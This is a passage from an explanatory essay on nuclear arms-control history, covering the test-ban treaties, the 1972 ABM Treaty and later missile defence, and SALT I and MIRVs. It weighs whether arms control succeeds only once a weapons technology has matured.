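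To resolve such doubts, scientists needed to measure explosions of known size at each site. In 1988 American and Soviet teams visited each other's test grounds and measured one explosion at each, using seismometers and cables buried near the device. The two governments then agreed on more detailed verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. It had taken sixteen years to settle how to verify the limit, even though the limit barely constrained weapons designers.

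### Why a complete ban came in 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions, whether for military or peaceful purposes. President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996 with the pen that Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. By then, the United States had conducted 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each.

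These figures are good evidence for the maturity claim, and so is the behaviour of the states that still wanted data. France broke its pause in testing for six more tests in 1995 and 1996, despite protests around the world, and then signed. China tested until July 1996 and signed two months later. India, which had made a single test in 1974, refused to sign, and both India and its rival Pakistan tested in 1998. The established nuclear powers gave up testing when they had tested designs to rely on, but India and Pakistan, with little or no test data, would not give it up.

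The ban also benefited the United States by preserving its lead in test data. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), specialists warn that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and gain a chance to catch up. The technology's maturity may therefore have helped in 1996 because the United States had little to lose by stopping, even though the parties were far from equal.

Maturity does not explain the date well, however. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 and settled many of its terms. The talks failed amid objections from the American weapons laboratories and worsening relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Most American warheads in service in 1996 came from designs of the 1970s and 1980s, so bomb design changed much less after those talks than politics did. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail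 Gorbachev stopped testing and invited Washington to join him. The United States, which had conducted more tests than any other country, declined and conducted 14 more in 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The end of the Cold War changed the decision. The Soviet Union made its last test in October 1990. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site on 29 August 1991, after 456 tests (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). A mass movement there had campaigned against the site because of the radiation, so fear of fallout still had some influence. In 1992 the US Congress voted to restrict testing and end it within four years, against the wishes of the first Bush administration. In 1995 the nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban when they asked other countries to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

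Computer simulation helped the 1996 ban mostly because of what people expected it to do later. The Clinton administration offered the laboratories new supercomputers, lasers and X-ray machines so they could maintain existing warheads without test explosions. But the first of these supercomputers to perform a trillion calculations a second did so only in December 1996, after the treaty was signed, and the main laser facility was not ready until 2009. The programme could not yet replace testing when governments negotiated the treaty, but it persuaded the laboratory directors that they could manage without tests, and their support made the ban easier to defend in Washington.

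The evidence suggests that governments had less to lose from a complete ban once the technology had matured, and that the end of the superpower rivalry made them willing to agree to one. Some people still doubted that enough had been learned from testing. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads and could not reliably detect cheating.

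### A treaty not yet in force

The CTBT can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. By November 2026, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but only 35 of the required 44 had ratified. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States.

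States have largely followed the ban anyway. The Korea Times reports fewer than twelve tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. North Korea carried out the only confirmed tests of this century, the last in 2017.

Monitoring has also improved. The treaty's organisation in Vienna runs a network that detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples for radioactive particles and gases. More than 90% of its planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready. Russia completed its 32 facilities in 2023 and still sends their data to Vienna, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, Chernenko's interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd. At the time of the interview, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an on-site inspection in Namibia, but they cannot carry out a real one until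 the treaty enters into force.

On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order confused specialists because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing nuclear devices, and it already carries out many kinds of test that involve no nuclear explosion (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Some observers thought Trump meant missile tests. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but Trump continued to talk about matching Russia and China.

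The administration has accused both countries of secret tests at very low yields, and both deny it. Early in 2026 it alleged that China had carried out one at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a September speech published by the association, that the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring the option. In an October speech with the same title, also published by the association, he called the available seismic data on the Lop Nur event inconclusive. The monitoring network can miss small explosions, and without inspections it may be impossible to tell a very small nuclear test from a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

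On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which looks after US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated a nuclear explosion muffled by a cavity.

Kimball's preferred remedy is for the nuclear powers to open some of their activities to one another before the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, in which scientists use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allen Dulles had similarly proposed at the May 1952 meeting that the United States and the Soviet Union send observers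 to each other's next atomic test.

In November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, repeated that Moscow would respond if any country conducted a nuclear test, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). The same article reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced plans for Trump to discuss nuclear weapons with the Russian and Chinese leaders at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Later in November Iran's delegate in Vienna argued that Trump's calls for testing violated a signatory's duty not to undermine a treaty before it enters into force, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

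## The ABM Treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile system has to find an incoming warhead, predict its path and destroy it within minutes. Both superpowers spent heavily on such systems in the 1960s, and in 1972 they agreed to build very few of them. The agreement covered ground-based interceptors already in production, but also weapons in space, at sea and in the air that nobody had built. The treaty is therefore a less straightforward example than supporters suggest for the claim that arms control succeeds only once a weapons technology matures.

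### How the defences worked

The US Army began its first antimissile system, Nike-Zeus, in the mid-1950s. Its radars turned mechanically to face a target, and according to *NIKE-X System*, a Bell Laboratories history, they could follow only one target at a time. The Zeus missile was also slow, so crews would have had to launch it while the warhead was still in space. A light decoy balloon and a heavy warhead travel together in a vacuum, and the radars could not reliably tell them apart. Planners expected to fire three Zeus missiles at each attacking missile.

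Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), described how engineers hoped to fix these faults in a successor called Nike-X. Its "phased-array" radars stayed still and steered their beams electronically, about a million times faster than a structure could turn, so one radar could follow many objects. A long-range interceptor, later named Spartan, would intercept warheads up to 700 kilometres from its launcher. The X-rays from its nuclear explosion would destroy even a hardened warhead 8 to 16 kilometres away. A short-range interceptor, Sprint, could climb 24 kilometres in ten seconds, so its crews could wait until incoming objects had entered the atmosphere, where air resistance slows light decoys more than heavy warheads. Both interceptors needed nuclear explosives because no guidance system of the time could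 reliably steer one missile into another.

The Soviet Union was building its own system around Moscow. Its Galosh interceptor, like Zeus, relied on mechanically steered radars and probably met its targets in space. McNamara thought it far inferior to Nike-X.

He also doubted that Nike-X could cope with a large Soviet attack. Soviet engineers could design better decoys. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, including one from the defence's own interceptors, would create a region that blocked radar. American scientists had too little data to predict the size of this "blackout", and the 1963 test ban had banned the explosions that would have supplied more. Programmers would have to write software in advance for every kind of attack, and they could test it against a large one only by simulation. Of the first six Sprint flights, one succeeded, two partly succeeded and three failed. Zeus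 had done better, succeeding in ten of fourteen attempts to intercept long-range missiles over the Pacific, but in a war hundreds would have arrived at once.

### The cost of one more warhead

Even a defence that worked could lose on cost. Write *n* for the number of interceptors the defender needs for each incoming warhead, *c* for the cost of an interceptor with its share of the radars, and *w* for the attacker's cost of adding a warhead. The defender loses the race whenever

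*n* × *c* > *w*.

The heavier of McNamara's two plans included 8,500 interceptors and would cost $17.6 billion before research, or about $2.1 million per interceptor. If crews fired three at each warhead, as the Army had planned with Zeus, stopping one would cost about $6.2 million. Suppose a Soviet missile with a single warhead cost $10 million, an invented figure. The defence would be cheaper than the attack. But if the Soviet Union could put six warheads on the missile for a total of $15 million, each warhead would cost $2.5 million, and stopping all six would cost about $37 million. Similarly, if three convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, crews would have to fire at four objects, and the cost of stopping one warhead would rise to about $25 million.

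The attacker can also choose the target at the last moment. A Sprint outside Chicago cannot protect Boston, so the defender must prepare for an extra warhead at every city. Sprints in the heavier plan cost about $0.42 million each, excluding radars, and three more at each of 50 cities would cost about $64 million. Spartan reduced this problem with its longer range, but it had to intercept warheads in space, where decoys worked best.

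McNamara's own estimates were less one-sided. His estimate of what the Soviet Union would have to spend on new mobile missiles to offset an American defence depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they needed to be able to kill in retaliation.

| American deaths that Soviet leaders thought necessary for deterrence | Soviet cost of offsetting $1 of American defence |
|---:|---:|
| 22 million | $0.25 |
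| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

The defence could win on these figures if Soviet leaders insisted on a very high level of destruction. But McNamara also expected the American system to cost 50 to 100 per cent more than the estimates. If it cost twice as much, the last figure would fall to about $0.83. The Soviet Union could also respond more cheaply than with mobile missiles, by fitting MIRVs and decoys to missiles it already had. McNamara calculated that the heavier defence would cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from about 100 million to 10 million if Moscow did nothing, but that deaths would rise to about 60 million if Moscow added MIRVs and decoys.

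A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, argued instead that even a missile defence that gave only partial protection would help, because Soviet leaders would no longer be certain of destroying American cities.

### How the two governments reached a limit

McNamara wanted both sides to hold back, but in 1967 he failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap", so he pushed McNamara into approving a thin defence against China (Spinardi, 2010, *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*). People living near the planned bases objected to having nuclear interceptors nearby. In 1969 Nixon moved the sites away from cities, renamed the system Safeguard and proposed up to twelve sites. The Senate split 50–50 in a key vote that August, and the vice-president's casting vote saved the programme.

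The opposition in Congress changed what the Pentagon wanted from the SALT negotiations. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. They accepted a low limit because Congress would not pay for twelve sites, and a treaty could at least hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When senators seemed willing to fund more sites around missile silos, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It later proposed placing thousands of short-range interceptors beside the silos. Nixon concluded that Moscow would accept only equal numbers.

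Kissinger's office, in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), defended the outcome on similar grounds. It argued that Congress would never approve the full Safeguard system and that the short-range defence of silos was "only a concept", whereas the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive system without an agreement. The notes were talking points for selling the treaty, so readers should treat their estimate of what Moscow might have built with some caution. Historians have much less evidence about why Soviet leaders, who had resisted limits in 1967, accepted low ones in 1970.

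### What the treaty limited

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles or preparing a base for such a defense. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A protocol of July 1974 cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

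Both parties could modernise the ABM systems they were allowed to keep. But Article V forbade them to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. The accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) extended the ban to interceptors that carried more than one independently guided warhead. Research short of testing remained legal.

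The negotiators also tried to cover inventions they could not yet describe. Agreed Statement D applied to any future defence based on "other physical principles" (lasers were an obvious candidate) with parts that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If either country created one, the two would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty.

Each party checked the other's compliance by national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. The negotiators focused on large radars, which took years to build and were easy to see from above, so each side would notice early if the other started work on a nationwide defence. For most phased-array radars, they capped the product of average power in watts and antenna area in square metres at three million. A radar with a 300-square-metre antenna, for example, could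 emit an average of up to 10 kilowatts. Early-warning radars could be more powerful, but new ones had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards.

In 1983 American satellites detected a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The monitoring had worked as the negotiators intended, but the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989, after years of argument, that the radar violated the treaty. It later dismantled the radar.

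### Mature or unfinished?

There is a good case that the treaty limited a mature technology. American engineers had worked on missile defence for seventeen years and knew how an attacker could defeat it. McNamara wrote in 1966 that the United States already had the technology to counter any defence the Soviet Union was likely to build. Interceptors, launchers and large radars were also distinct enough for negotiators to define and count.

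But the stalemate was between offence and defence, which is different from a stalemate between two countries. Laird and Packard expected further work on missile defence to favour the United States. They thought the treaty would hold back Soviet deployment while American research continued, and the Pentagon and White House staff insisted on a withdrawal clause for the same reason. At least one side's defence leaders therefore did not believe in the kind of stalemate that the maturity claim requires.

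Performance had not levelled off either. McNamara pointed out that if the government had built the Zeus system the Army proposed in 1959, it would have had to replace most of Zeus with Nike-X almost before Zeus became operational, and he expected Nike-X to become obsolete just as quickly. Kissinger's office hoped silo defence would be ready to deploy within about five years. Ground-based defences were easy to count by 1972, but they were still changing quickly and could not yet do the job the public expected of them.

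Article V was an early limit. According to a narrative published with the treaty's text, the ban on sea-, air-, space- and mobile land-based systems was meant to "decrease the pressures of technological change". By that account, the two governments wanted to ban these systems before the technology could upset the balance between them.

The treaty's early effect is harder to judge. The Pentagon wanted thousands of interceptors around its silos and did not get them, but events at Grand Forks suggest that Congress would have refused to fund them anyway. Safeguard became fully operational there on 28 September 1975, after the United States had spent more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, according to Spinardi. Congress voted almost at once to close it, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976, although the treaty allowed the site to stay. This fits Royse's view that states give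 up weapons they do not find useful. It is also evidence against the common belief that a big weapons programme cannot be stopped once deployment has begun.

### The dispute over tests in space

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funded work on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Article V seemed to forbid testing any of these in space, but in October 1985 the administration announced that a broader reading of the treaty was legally correct.

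The Reagan administration's lawyers relied on Article II, which described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. They argued that if the treaty's bans covered only that 1972 hardware, they did not apply to a laser in orbit. They added that Agreed Statement D, which dealt with defences based on new physical principles, would be pointless if Article V had already banned them.

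Defenders of the traditional reading replied that Article II defined an ABM system by its purpose, as any system to counter strategic missiles in flight, and that "currently" only introduced a list of examples. They also argued that Article V did not ban fixed, land-based lasers, and that Statement D kept either country from deploying them without an amendment. The traditional reading fits the text better because it gives both passages a purpose without ignoring the word "currently".

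Reagan's government claimed a right to the broad interpretation but said it would keep to the traditional one, and Congress later withheld money for tests that would breach the traditional interpretation. Even so, the treaty may have prevented little. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that the new technologies were not mature enough to justify testing or deployment when Reagan left office. The limit on space-based defences lasted through the 1980s partly because neither country had any ready to deploy.

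But both leaders cared a great deal about what SDI might become. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. A weapon that does not work can therefore still block a deal if one side hopes to build it and its rival fears that it will succeed.

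### Why the United States withdrew

Either party could withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". In May 1972 the American delegation said it might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach such an agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. It withdrew on 13 June 2002, after President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

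New technology was part of the reason. By the late 1990s many supporters of missile defence believed it was ready for serious testing and deployment. Interceptors no longer needed nuclear explosives, and in October 1999 an American prototype destroyed a dummy warhead by colliding with it. According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, the Bush administration thought the ban on sea-, air-, space- and mobile land-based systems was holding back its work. By then the treaty was restraining a government that wanted to do what the treaty banned, which is better evidence that it prevented something than anything from the 1970s.

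Decoys were still a problem, however. *Wrong Plan*, an article in the archive of physicist Richard Garwin, argued that easily deployed decoys would mislead the interceptor the Pentagon was planning. In September 2000 President Clinton postponed a decision on deployment because he lacked confidence in the technology. The prototype hit its target in two more tests in 2001, but it had not shown that it could pick out a warhead among realistic decoys. Between Clinton's decision and Bush's, the president's views had changed far more than the technology had.

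The expected enemy had also changed, and American planners now worried about a handful of missiles from North Korea or Iran. A rich country can afford to spend more on stopping missiles than a poor country spends on building them. To use invented figures, if North Korea spent $200 million on ten missiles and stopping them cost $1 billion, the United States could easily find the money. This argument did not depend on new technology. McNamara had already estimated in 1966 that a $3.3 billion system could cut American deaths in a strike by 25 Chinese missiles from 4% of the population to almost none.

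Politics therefore explains the withdrawal better than technology does. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was much weaker. Clinton had tried to amend the treaty to permit a limited defence, but Moscow refused. When Bush withdrew, President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018 he presented several new nuclear weapons, designed to evade missile defences, as Russia's response to the withdrawal.

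The treaty's timing fits poorly with the claim that arms control succeeds only once a technology matures. The treaty lasted thirty years while missile defence worked poorly, and the United States left once its leaders thought the technology was worth having. If the stalemate ended then, as a defender of the claim could reply, a stalemate can be temporary, and a limit that depends on one may last only until a party expects a breakthrough.

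### Missile defence in late 2026

The defence that followed the withdrawal uses interceptors in silos, as Safeguard did, but they destroy warheads by colliding with them. The United States placed the first of them in Alaska and California in 2004 and had 44 by the end of 2017. A little over half of the system's interception tests had succeeded by the end of 2023. It is designed to stop a small attack and could not stop a full Russian one.

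In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, against every kind of missile from any country. In September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower system, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed energy. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that would meet Trump's full order, so the two figures probably describe different systems.

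The most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which Article V would have banned. Some of them would attack a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it can release decoys or separate warheads. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a small fraction are near a given launch site at any moment. Critics cited in *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* think that stopping even ten missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites. If ten missiles required 20,000 satellites, *n* in the cost formula would be 2,000. Against a missile costing $20 million, an invented figure, each interceptor would have to cost less than $10,000 for the defence to keep pace with additional missiles launched together from the same area.

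More than fifty years after the superpowers banned space-based missile defences, nobody has fielded one. Guetlein insists that orbital interceptors are physically possible and that American companies have the technology to build them, but the constellation of weapons does not yet exist, as Scoles (2026) explains in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed the first of four planned milestones, which involved ground tests. Flight tests should begin in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that a final test in 2029 would try to destroy a missile in flight, and that purchases could follow from 2030.

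The programme's future may depend on funding before it depends on engineering. Congress gave the orbital interceptors $5.6 billion in 2025, but in September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that a further $18 billion requested for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass. *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was continuing with funds already committed. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports a former defence official's warning that the cost, partisan disputes and Trump's personal association with the project could end it when he leaves office.

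## SALT I and the failure to stop multiple warheads

On 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers on each side but let both countries put more warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union had yet to test one. Several American officials had argued for a ban while there was still time, and the Senate had voted overwhelmingly for a halt. American records suggest that the White House understood the weapon fairly well and wanted it, which counts against blaming the lack of a ban on the weapon's newness, as supporters of the maturity claim might.

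### What the Interim Agreement froze

The SALT negotiations opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced the *Interim Agreement* (1972; online copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). It barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. Each could finish the submarine launchers it had under construction, and could add some more if it scrapped an equal number of older launchers. The ICBM figures below come from *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based on American archives.

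| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine launchers in service or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed after scrapping older ones | 710 | 950 |

The Soviet Union could therefore have about 640 more launchers than the United States. The agreement left out long-range bombers, which helped the Americans. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter 1977) lists 455 American and 140 Soviet bombers in mid-1972. But the White House relied mainly on MIRVs to offset the Soviet lead in launchers. In June 1972, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

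The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them, whereas missiles could be stored in warehouses. Building a silo took months of digging and pouring concrete at a fixed site. Missile submarines took years to build in a few known shipyards, and each had a set number of tubes. Both governments made the same promises about satellites as in the ABM Treaty, and the American delegation stressed that the promises covered submarines in port and those still fitting out.

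The agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. It barred them from turning silos for light ICBMs into silos for modern heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The Americans issued their own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The two sides did agree that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Making a silo 15 per cent wider and deeper would increase its volume by about half (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19, which carried six warheads.

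The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as "a holding action" that gave negotiators time to work on fuller limits. Both countries broadly kept to the launcher ceilings, even after the five-year agreement expired in October 1977. It is less clear that the ceilings prevented much. The United States had stopped adding ICBMs in the late 1960s. By Potter's figures, Soviet ICBMs rose by 214 in the year to mid-1971 but by only 14 in the following year, so that build-up had slowed before the agreement took effect. The agreement let Moscow keep adding submarine missiles, and their number rose from 500 in 1972 to 784 in 1975.

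### What one launcher could carry

The first missiles with several warheads dropped them in a cluster around one target, a system known as MRV, for multiple re-entry vehicle. A MIRVed missile has an extra stage, the "bus", with its own guidance and small thrusters. After the main rockets burn out, the bus aims at one target and releases a warhead, then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases another, so the warheads can land far apart.

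By the mid-1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos, with three warheads each, and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines, with about ten each. Together they carried

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 = 1,650 + 4,960 = 6,610 warheads.

SALT counted these missiles as 1,046 launchers, although the number of warheads they could deliver had risen more than sixfold with no added launchers. In June 1972, Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, used a lower estimate to reassure Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. According to Kieninger, Haig wrote that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 on the Soviet side.

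MIRVs also increased the advantage of striking first. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at (these figures are invented). If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys about 800 silos, leaving the victim with 200 missiles and the attacker with none. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo, raising the chance of destroying it to 96%, and needs only 667 missiles. The attacker then has 333 missiles left and the victim has about 40. In a crisis, each side would have reason to fire first and to fear that the other would.

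Potter traces this argument to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses. He thought it was much weaker by 1969, at least for the Americans. In the example, the victim's 40 surviving missiles would still carry 120 warheads, enough to wreck a country, and an attack on silos would not harm submarines at sea. Submarine-launched missiles made up 29% of American strategic missiles and bombers in 1969, but only 14% of Soviet ones. The Soviet Union therefore had more to fear from American MIRVs than the United States had from Soviet ones, although American debate focused mostly on the danger to Minuteman.

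### From the first flight test to deployment

President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. The Pentagon wanted more warheads than the Soviet defences around Moscow could stop, and MIRVs were a cheap way to get them. Two years later State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, including MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that any ban on MIRV tests would need inspectors on Soviet soil, although there was evidence that satellites could verify compliance.

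The United States first flight-tested multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) on 16 August 1968. Within days Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and President Johnson had to call off the opening of arms talks. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on SALT, later argued that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, would have been ready to propose a complete ban on both MIRVs and missile defences. If he was right, the invasion ended the two countries' earliest chance to agree on such a ban.

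Nixon did not begin talks until November 1969, and testing continued in the meantime. Engineers had flown seven Minuteman tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year. In June, Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation, urged the government to propose that both sides "stop where we are". His plan would have frozen launchers and banned both MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon did not let him present it to the Soviet Union.

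In the House of Representatives, 113 members sponsored resolutions for a freeze on MIRV testing and deployment, and a subcommittee heard 15 witnesses in July and August. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, defended the programme. He said American warheads had to be spread out because Soviet interceptors carried nuclear warheads so large that one explosion might destroy a whole cluster. Critics answered that existing missiles could already overwhelm the Soviet defences, and that the United States would have time to respond if those defences grew.

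*Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a report by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, discussed a "point of no return" in MIRV testing. Each country could watch the other's tests but could not count the warheads on its deployed missiles. Once one side had tested enough to trust its MIRVs, the other would therefore have to assume that it was deploying them and respond. The subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had reached that point, but it warned that little time was left and urged the government to give a MIRV freeze high priority at SALT.

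In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution by Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, that called on both superpowers to immediately suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service that June, and the first submarine with Poseidons went on patrol in 1971. Potter's date of mid-1970 for the first American MIRV deployment is correct for the land-based missiles, though Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

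### Watching tests and counting warheads

Potter cites Ted Greenwood's finding that the United States could detect every long-range missile fired from Soviet test sites. Satellites and radars followed the flight, while ships and aircraft near the impact area recorded the warheads coming down. But once a missile is deployed, its warheads cannot be counted from a distance, because several small ones fit under the same nose cone as one large one. An inspector would have to look inside or use something like an X-ray machine at close range. Visits would also have to come at short notice, before the host could swap the warheads. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official who opposed MIRVs, doubted that even the United States would accept such inspections.

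Some witnesses at the House hearings thought the Soviet Union might cheat on a test ban by flying a MIRV bus but releasing only one warhead, launching from deep inside the country, or hiding the warheads from radar among strips of metal. A MIRV programmed to drop its warheads close together also looks much like an MRV, and American analysts were already arguing over which of the two the Soviet Union was testing. Most of the witnesses therefore wanted to ban tests of both. The subcommittee added that the two sides would need rules for carrying out other missile launches.

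Such tricks might have hidden a few tests but probably not a whole programme. The American schedule called for 28 Minuteman tests by mid-1970. Suppose a cheating state needed as many tests and each had only a 20% chance of being detected, an invented figure that is pessimistic about detection. The chance that all 28 would escape notice is 0.8²⁸, or about one in 500. A state might still learn something useful from a few secret flights, but its generals would have to rely on their most important weapon with very little evidence that it worked.

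### The offers of April 1970

When full negotiations began in April 1970, both sides proposed a MIRV ban, but neither proposal had much chance. The American proposal banned testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspections. It would have let the United States keep building a weapon it had nearly finished testing, while preventing Soviet designers from testing theirs. The Soviet proposal allowed no inspections and banned production and deployment but not testing, which would have let Soviet designers catch up.

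Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger proposed a ban because Congress wanted one, but designed the offer to fail by attaching inspections they expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave the same account in his memoirs. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, quotes it in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). He adds that the conditions were harsher than Dobrynin remembered, since Washington also wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and have the Soviet Union dismantle early-warning radars. Kissinger wrote that the offer gave the administration a "positive public posture".

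The inspections were hard to justify on technical grounds. Kissinger's scientific advisers and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy both concluded that American intelligence could monitor a ban without them. McCloy complained to Nixon that June that the proposal was not reasonable. He also doubted that the two sides could negotiate a MIRV ban later if they left it out of the main agreement.

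Support for a ban went beyond the arms controllers. Two of Kissinger's aides, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Lawrence Lynn, came to support Smith's plan. Even Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, acknowledged in June 1969 that a ban would be in the American interest, though he had changed his mind by September. The Joint Chiefs opposed it throughout, arguing that a moratorium meant trusting "an unpredictable adversary". Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really did not want to give way.

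Their reasons had little to do with uncertainty about the technology. According to Krepon in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the talks, and Kissinger regarded MIRVs as the American counterweight. Laird later recalled that Congress was hostile to defence spending and that MIRVs added warheads without the cost of more missiles. The military also wanted them to attack more targets, including Soviet silos. MIRVs were originally meant to get through Soviet missile defences. That purpose mattered less once the ABM Treaty kept those defences small, but deployment continued.

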